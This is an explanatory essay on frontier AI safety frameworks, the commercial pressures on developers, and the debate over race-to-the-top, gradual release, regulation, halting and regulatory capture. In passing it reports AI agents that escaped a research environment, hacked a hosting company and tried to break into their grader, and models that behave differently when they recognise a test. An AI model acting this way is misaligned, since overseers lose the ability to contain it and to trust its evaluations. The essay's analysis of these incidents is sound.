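# Whether frontier AI development can stay safe under commercial pressure and flexible definitions of safety

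## What frontier developers have promised and what is at stake commercially

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models are general-purpose, so the same system can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on its own. Since 2018 these companies have promised, in various forms, to hold back models that they cannot make safe. They also compete for customers, investors and staff, and they mostly decide for themselves what "safe" means and whether a model qualifies. People, including the companies' own employees, disagree about whether the promises can hold under those conditions.

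Developers test for dangerous abilities because training does not separate useful knowledge from harmful knowledge. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may help someone else grow a pathogen, and a model that finds bugs for a software team can find them for an attacker. Developers also cannot say exactly what a new model will be able to do until they have examined it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence prepared with guidance from over 100 experts. It records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

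### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of the resulting frameworks. They differ considerably, but a typical one sets a threshold, describes how to test whether a model has reached it, and then sets out the safeguard and the decision that follow.

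The company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by guiding an amateur through making a weapon. From that it derives a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for specified safeguards. It then tests the model against the threshold with sets of expert questions, trials of how much the model helps a novice, and "red teams" who act as attackers. Testing with too little effort makes a model look less capable than it is, so seven of the twelve companies also commit to drawing out its full abilities.

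There are two main kinds of safeguards. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run the model without restrictions. The other controls use of the model by filtering dangerous requests, checking who customers are and monitoring accounts. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it, hold it back or stop developing it. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. A promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready is called a pause commitment.

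In a simple case, a company promises that if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon, the company will first put stronger security, limits on use and live monitoring in place. This is close to a threshold in the version of Anthropic's framework that applied through most of 2025. OpenAI's framework has two levels. The company must have safeguards ready before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development for one at the "Critical" level. The "Critical" requirement applies even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, since someone could steal it or it could misbehave inside the company.

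The if-then form lets people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive agree on what to do if it does, before a finished product with revenue attached is waiting for approval. It has been of some use. Developers added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution under their frameworks, because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But every step still depends on the company's judgement, including how much help is "significant", how hard to test, and when the safeguards are good enough.

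### The promises from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains the earliest of the well-known promises. The company worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter included no tests or thresholds.

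In July 2023, seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks. The commitments included little about what would happen if the companies found a danger.

The first safety frameworks came from Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework that December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025.

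Legislators have since made part of this compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, places safety duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

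The Californian law binds a developer to its own framework but lets the developer choose the thresholds, so how developers write and revise their frameworks matters a good deal. By May 2026, Anthropic's website listed eight versions of its framework (Anthropic, 2026). Outside assessors have found uneven compliance with companies' frameworks. In the latest promise, made in September 2026, leaders of several developers backed a joint slowdown.

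### Where the commercial pressure comes from

Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why a developer might spend less on safety than society would want. Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers, and a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before its initial public offering in November 2026, so detailed figures are now available on what one developer stands to lose.

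Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before a share sale in the United States. Anthropic reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter alone, which comes to $68 billion when multiplied by four. The most comparable figure for OpenAI is its annualised revenue, which passed $40 billion in August 2026, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*.

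Some of this money is directly connected to safety. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If that share held for the first nine months, it would be roughly $2 billion, which gives an idea of what strict enforcement can cost. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half of all sales passed through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users.

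**Fundraising and share price.** Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO on November 19, 2026, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17, giving the company a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), published by ABC News. Around noon, the market value had been $2.01 trillion, about $260 billion higher than at the close. OpenAI, reportedly valued at $852 billion in March, is preparing its own listing at about $1 trillion.

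These prices assume growth that has not happened yet. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI projects revenue above $280 billion in 2030, about seven times its August rate. A long pause would be hard to reconcile with that forecast. Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot simply vote for faster releases, because a special class of shares keeps power with the seven founders. But a fall in the share price would still make it more expensive for the company to raise capital and reduce its employees' wealth.

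**Release timing.** A lead in this market can disappear within months. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but said the lead "could be fleeting", particularly as Google was raising $80 billion for its own expansion. By the autumn Anthropic's growth had slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading of the prospectus, puts third-quarter growth at about 45% over the previous quarter. Mowshowitz calls that disappointing by the company's standards and attributes it largely to a poor reception for several of its models while OpenAI's newest impressed users. This is one observer's explanation, but if it is even partly right, a few months with the second-best model is enough to slow a developer's growth.

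Developers reserve data-centre capacity years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven contracts in the prospectus to $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't use the machines. From the same filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future computing and infrastructure leases, while Mowshowitz puts all commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lowest figure is about six times Anthropic's annualised revenue. OpenAI aims to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030.

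A company that paused training or held back a model would therefore keep paying for idle capacity while losing the income meant to cover it. Anthropic is not short of money in the near term. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the flotation, and in the second quarter it earned $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year came from an accounting charge on convertible notes. It could afford a short delay, but its contracts would make a long one harder to afford.

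**Staff pay held in shares.** Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold shares worth a combined $232 billion, according to reports collected in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The average is nearly $44 million each, though the shares may be spread unevenly. The people who run the tests, write the thresholds and advise on release therefore have a personal financial stake in the outcome. Employees also exert pressure in favour of safety, which is why many of them joined. The prospectus warns investors that morale may fall and people may leave if they come to think the company is not living up to its values.

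### What "safe" can mean

Developers use "safe" in at least four senses. The first is protection against misuse: a person should not be able to use the model to build a weapon or attack a computer network. The second is control, meaning that the model should not pursue aims of its own in ways its developer cannot correct. The third is harmlessness to the people who use the product, who can suffer from false medical advice or discriminatory decisions. The fourth is security, above all preventing theft of the model's weights.

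A model that is safe in one sense may not be safe in the others. It can refuse every question about pathogens and still give its users bad advice, or behave well in all respects until someone steals it and removes the restrictions. Companies' safety frameworks also cover different risks, so two companies can each truthfully report that a model met their own framework and mean quite different things. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, while Google DeepMind's includes both misuse and misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend). Cohere, which sells to businesses, focuses on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

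Even developers who mean the same thing by "safety" have no agreed way to measure it. Unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, AI developers typically do not use numerical limits on risk, as Bengio and colleagues note. In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR found no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, although the frameworks are meant to keep risk at such a level. Outsiders also have no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before the model is released.

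Whether a model counts as safe also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold is based on how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Some companies instead use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rival models. By that measure, a model as dangerous as a competitor's may count as adding little risk, even if the total risk from both is high, and each company's release makes the next company's easier to justify. Such a definition is elastic, meaning that a company can call the same facts safe or unsafe as convenient. Companies may adopt an elastic definition in good faith, because the science is unsettled.

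The tests leave room for interpretation. A red team may find nothing because it lacked time or access. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use and may behave differently in each. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

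## The main views on whether commercial developers can stay safe

When tests leave this much to judgement, a lot depends on who judges and what they stand to gain. There are five main positions on whether commercial developers can judge well. The positions overlap in places (Anthropic and OpenAI both now ask for legislation, for example), but they differ on how competition affects a well-meaning company.

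All sides gained new material for their arguments in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The economic damage was small and nobody was hurt.

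### Race to the top

Race to the top is the theory that a successful, careful company pulls its rivals towards safer practice. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build powerful AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer was to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom. The essay, published in September, proposes "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

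*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his second essay, from November, describes several ways the upward pull should work. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract staff. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competition for staff could influence even a rival that cared nothing for safety, as long as it wanted to hire the same engineers.

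Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can influence the others more, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

The spread of safety frameworks is one test of the theory. Anthropic's was the first, and eleven other companies followed. This order fits the theory, but the idea came from METR, and companies had also promised frameworks at the Seoul summit. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's framework as a "leading model" that helped inspire the summit commitments.

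The companies also copied the document unevenly. Some of their frameworks left out its most demanding provisions, the conditions for halting release or development. Anthropic's influence can also weaken rivals' commitments. The company has since dropped its own pause commitment, and rivals that follow its lead could do the same.

A second test came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This was quicker and more specific than the response to the first framework. But OpenAI had its own reasons to invite inspection so soon after the Hugging Face attack, so this is only moderate evidence for the theory.

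Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards better practice, but argues that by racing at the front it also induces them to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks this is a good trade only if the practices at the "top" are good enough, and that they fall far short. He also doubts the evidence from hiring, because a candidate eager to fit in may name whatever practice the company is proud of.

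Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still speed up its competitors, though he says the effect is weaker. His main reply is that many organisations can now build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on how they build it. Neither he nor Mowshowitz estimates how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, though the argument largely depends on it.

### Gradual release

OpenAI argues for releasing models in steps because it thinks "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive as a sudden jump. It thought it could prepare only by practising, which meant treating each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to need. For this reason, it held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, and thinks the best way to make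 the next one safe is to learn from the current one while it is in use.

OpenAI also argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual change gives people and institutions time to adapt and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. Its *Our principles* gives the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Society would then need defences that work against any pathogen, and those take time to build. OpenAI adds that gradual release is not its only safety strategy.

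Customers also give a company reasons to be careful. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions do not trust AI enough to adopt it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he describes safeguards as part of the infrastructure for adoption. This is plausible for safety that customers can see. A business will notice if a model leaks its files, but it cannot detect a slightly higher chance that a stranger builds a weapon. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breaking accounts also suggests that some customers want fewer safeguards.

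OpenAI does not claim that the market can set the right speed. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the incentives around commercial and national competition as "hard to escape" and calls for an international organisation that could slow development. Lehane wants Congress to pass mandatory rules and governments to agree on when developers should slow or stop.

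OpenAI has changed its position on regulation. *AI progress and recommendations* argued that AI at roughly the level of capability available at the time should face minimal additional regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support, citing the recent jump in capabilities. The change may be an honest response to new evidence, but it also came two months after OpenAI's models attacked another company.

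The July incident is a problem for the gradual release approach because it happened in a research environment, not in a product customers were using. Lehane responds that OpenAI has strengthened the isolation of its research systems, expanded monitoring during training and testing, and added a mandatory evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model. These measures are sensible, but they are precautions taken before release, which is closer to the older approach OpenAI says it has outgrown. Learning from use also works only if mistakes are small enough to survive. OpenAI allows for this by saying it may test riskier models in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users.

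Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already taking a gradual approach when it released GPT-2 in stages, and that many safety experts valued the caution given what they knew then. If he is right, OpenAI is now describing reasonable caution as excessive.

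Another dispute concerns what limits OpenAI now accepts. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. It also asks for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof that safeguards are sufficient before development passes each threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the demand for proof, which could constrain developers if someone else judged whether they had met it. But "evolving limits" remains a flexible definition until someone specifies who can change the limits and on what evidence.

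### Binding rules

Many people accept that developers mean what they promise but still expect the promises to fail. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none can risk losing customers by slowing down first. Researchers use formal models of races to study when this reasoning holds.

Some of the people best placed to judge the commercial pressure on developers work for them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Amodei goes further and describes his own industry as a danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him listing AI companies just after authoritarian governments, because the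 companies control large data centres and have daily contact with millions of people.

Some state legislators and Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, argue that safety measures should be compulsory. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from lawmakers behind three state laws, calls recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei, who had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that legal force, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

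Opponents question whether the law can keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. A commentary in Lawfare warns that the definitions of AI in many bills may not fit later models. A legislature that fixes a threshold in statute may soon be regulating the wrong systems, but leaving the threshold to developers, as California largely does, brings back the flexible definitions that the law was meant to address.

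David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, expects an approval agency to create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules do not address catastrophic risk, so they show that China is willing to regulate AI but not that it would accept limits on its most capable models.

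Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue the maker. This rule is also binding, and it does not require predicting which abilities will be dangerous. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026. Strict liability means that a claimant does not have to prove negligence.

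Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability, but neither thinks it is enough on its own. One reason is that a company cannot compensate people for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. In his November essay, Amodei therefore asks for federal rules on risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, pacing and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules. Amodei and Lehane both ask for legislation, so the dispute is increasingly over who writes the rules and how much discretion they leave to developers.

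### Stopping development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that no company can build superintelligence safely with present methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) bases this claim on how developers train models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour in training scores well, without writing its goals directly, and many different inner aims could produce the same behaviour. The book compares this to evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes but did not stop them from inventing contraception.

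A superintelligence whose aims had drifted in that way would have no reason to preserve people and would have the means to overpower them. Developers could not learn from the failure, because it would leave no one able to correct it. Yudkowsky told a New York Times journalist, in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares urges people to act on the warning signs immediately.

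If they are right, a sincere company with no investors would fail too. Commercial pressure increases the danger by leaving less time for care, but removing it would not make the project safe.

Other critics say that Anthropic's founders drew hesitant companies into the race, first through their earlier research and then by starting a well-funded competitor. Google's leaders, for example, did not commit fully to very large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that developed ChatGPT's forerunners, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four of Anthropic's seven founders also worked on the January 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size.

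The Google example weakens the claim that somebody else would have built the same thing just as soon. But most of it concerns work done at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, and it is poor evidence about what would happen if Anthropic withdrew now, when several capable rivals are close behind.

Amodei says that stopping is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think safe development was impossible. He also considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are much more useful to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of a halt reply that training a powerful model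 takes enormous computing facilities, which inspectors could find, and that nobody has yet seriously tried to negotiate an international agreement.

People who disagree about the probability of an AI takeover favor different remedies. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, part of a debate with the philosopher William MacAskill, includes an alternative estimate of perhaps 1% to 40%. At those odds, many partial measures would be worth trying and a total halt would not be the only reasonable response, though even a 1% risk would be extraordinary for a commercial product.

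Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the theory itself as unfalsifiable. They have a stake in the answer because they run an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their criticism still has some force, because the July incident is equally consistent with the prediction that models will pursue aims their developers did not choose and with the milder view that such failures are serious engineering faults that developers can find and fix.

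### Marketing and regulatory capture

The remaining position is that safety talk serves the companies that engage in it. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He means that Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and audits over billions of dollars in revenue, but a start-up cannot, and neither can many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

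When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead, since they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin reports that he objected to what they wanted in return. Amodei had said that some forms of coordination would need government help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sacks told the companies to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff, and said that the companies would reveal "another bid for regulatory capture" if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

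Karpf is on the opposite side politically and wants much more government enforcement. He believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf writes that Amodei is worried, but "not worried enough to delay going public".

He has the same suspicion of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar pay from funders who are invested in Anthropic, he doubts their independence. If they earn a fifth as much for comparable work, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are assessing. Hanley and Rao agree with Sacks on antitrust. Their article in the liberal Washington Monthly, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

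Anthropic defends itself mainly by pointing to the content of its proposals. Amodei says the company tries to slow frontier developers while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's original accusation "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic backed California's law because federal progress was slow, and that simple national standards could protect smaller firms.

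The exemptions answer the charge about start-ups well, but they are a weaker answer for a developer just behind the leaders, which would have to meet the same rules with less revenue. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, grants that large companies find compliance easier but denies that this settles the matter. He argues that restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules better than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

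Critics can also accuse Sacks of self-interest. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, which may gain from lighter regulation. A financial motive on either side is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong.

The reaction of investors is evidence against the simpler charge that warnings about AI are advertising. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were feeding public hostility to AI and opposition to data centres, and asked him to present a more positive image. Warnings could still impress some customers or recruits while harming the industry as a whole.

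Developers can also have mixed motives without realizing it. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) reads Amodei's call to slow down partly as self-deception. Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, also rejects Yudkowsky's thesis, so his doubts about Amodei do not come from a wish to stop development.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

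Some of these differences are about values, such as how much risk is acceptable in exchange for new medicines. Others are about facts.

The "race to the top" argument depends on competitors matching each other's restraint even when it loses them money. Publishing a safety framework costs little, so rivals copying one is weak evidence for the argument. The strongest evidence would be a company holding back a product because a rival had done so.

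Whether a careful company makes AI development safer depends partly on how much it speeds up its competitors. A few months of acceleration might be worth accepting in exchange for better safeguards across the industry, but several years probably would not be. No one can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so estimates of the acceleration depend on details such as when competitors changed their budgets and plans.

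The case for gradual release depends on dangerous failures appearing in smaller forms first. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to differ from earlier ones, because a sufficiently capable system would leave no chance to recover. The Hugging Face attack is mildly encouraging because it was recoverable and led OpenAI to tighten its controls, but one case at one level of ability cannot show that failures will stay recoverable as systems become more capable.

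**Will developers still show restraint when it requires a larger commercial sacrifice?** Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf predicts that the company will revise its proposals when they become inconvenient, and supporters of binding rules expect competition to push any company to do the same. Developers' written policies and past decisions are directly relevant to this question.

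The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic and OpenAI is much weaker if they support rules that cost them more than their smaller competitors, and somewhat stronger if they support only rules they already meet.

**Can governments act together and in time?** Binding rules need competent enforcement at home and some restraint from other countries. A complete halt needs far more of both, because a single well-equipped country outside the agreement could defeat it.

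## How to tell a principled stance from a rationalised one

Karpf can think without contradiction that Amodei is sincere and that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they become inconvenient. People can sincerely believe a reason that has no effect on what they do, so the sincerity of a company's leaders is weak evidence that it will keep its promises.

A stance is principled if the stated reasons determine what the company does, even when they go against the company's interests. It is rationalised if people fit the reasons to a decision they already favour on other grounds, whether or not they notice. Suppose a company releases a model after its safety team reports that the risk is acceptable. The report influenced the decision if a bad report would have stopped the release. But it made no difference if the company would have found another argument for going ahead, such as that a rival's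 model is just as dangerous, even if everyone who wrote the report believed it.

Experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that people can rationalise without knowing it. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a paper on how AI developers show good intentions, Rosenstock (2023) warns against assuming that misleading signals are deliberate. Under that assumption, anyone who questioned what a company's statements mean would be accusing it of bad faith. A company may also be principled about one danger and rationalise about another, so it is safer to judge individual decisions than whole companies.

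A single decision rarely shows whether a company's stance is principled or rationalised. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for broad release. That may be the whole explanation, but calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities, and a company short of computing power might restrict a model that it could not have offered to everyone anyway. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several plausible reasons why Anthropic kept a later model internal. The model could be specialised for the company's own work or too dangerous to release, or its release could speed up competitors.

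Later events can help show why a company withheld a model. A company acting from caution should release the model when the safeguards are ready, while one short of computing power will release it when new data centres open. A company seeking publicity gets most of the benefit on the day of the announcement and has little reason to delay the release for long. When several motives support the same decision, it helps to ask whether the safety reason would have been enough by itself.

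### Costly signals

An act is evidence of a company's sincerity if an insincere company would have been less likely to do it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the conditions for this in an example about hiring. An employer cannot see which applicants produce work worth 1 and which produce work worth 2. Applicants can buy education, which does not change their productivity but costs the more productive ones half as much per unit. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

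If the required amount is 1.5 units of education, a less productive applicant who buys it ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without it. A productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than 1. Only the productive applicants buy the education, so the employer's belief is correct. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

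Biologists took longer to agree on this point. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that displays such as the peacock's train are honest because they burden the animal. Penn and Számadó (2019) review the later theory in *The Handicap Principle* and reject that idea. They argue that cost alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that signals can stay honest because honest and dishonest signallers face different costs or gain different benefits.

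The size of a company's sacrifice is a poor guide on its own to whether its stance is principled. Forgoing $1 billion by delaying a model shows little if the company didn't have the computers to run it. A careful company may give up almost nothing by inviting an outside evaluator, but the invitation can still be good evidence because a careless company would have more to lose.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, apply the theory to AI. They describe four ways to make a signal costly:

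- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example for testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** accepting a continuing expense, such as regular verification.
- **Reducible costs:** paying now for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

A frontier developer's promise is only as strong as the public's willingness to punish the developer for breaking it. Research spending that the developer can reduce is also weak evidence of a principled stance when the research would have been a good investment anyway.

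### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting something as progress on safety when it is not, or not mainly. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, though one reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Scholl's main example of greenwashing is Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve, which the company reportedly spent far more to advertise than to maintain. He also mentions hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs probably do a little good, and some of the people who put them up care about the environment, but hotels might care less if water were cheaper. Safetywashing can likewise involve useful work and sincere people.

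The accusation of safetywashing is easy to misuse. A commenter on *beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but people disagree about what safe AI development looks like. The word could then become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different approach. Someone who works on discriminatory outputs because they consider them a serious danger is not safetywashing, even if others think catastrophic risks matter more.

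In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report safety scores, measure anything apart from general ability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into a single capabilities score that captured about 70% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score.

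Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation was 82% for a test of everyday moral knowledge and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance tests, correlate at about 82%. A developer could raise its scores on such benchmarks by training a larger model and then announce the result as progress on safety.

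Other dangers grew with capability. More capable models flattered users more (a correlation of −67% between capability and safety) and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon (−88%). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise argues that a newer model may deserve a worse safety score because it is more capable. GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

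The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a 96% correlation with accuracy and the other only 20%. When the correlation is high, a better score would probably have come with a more capable model anyway, so it is poor evidence of extra effort on safety. The property being measured can still be important, since a more truthful model may well be safer in some respects.

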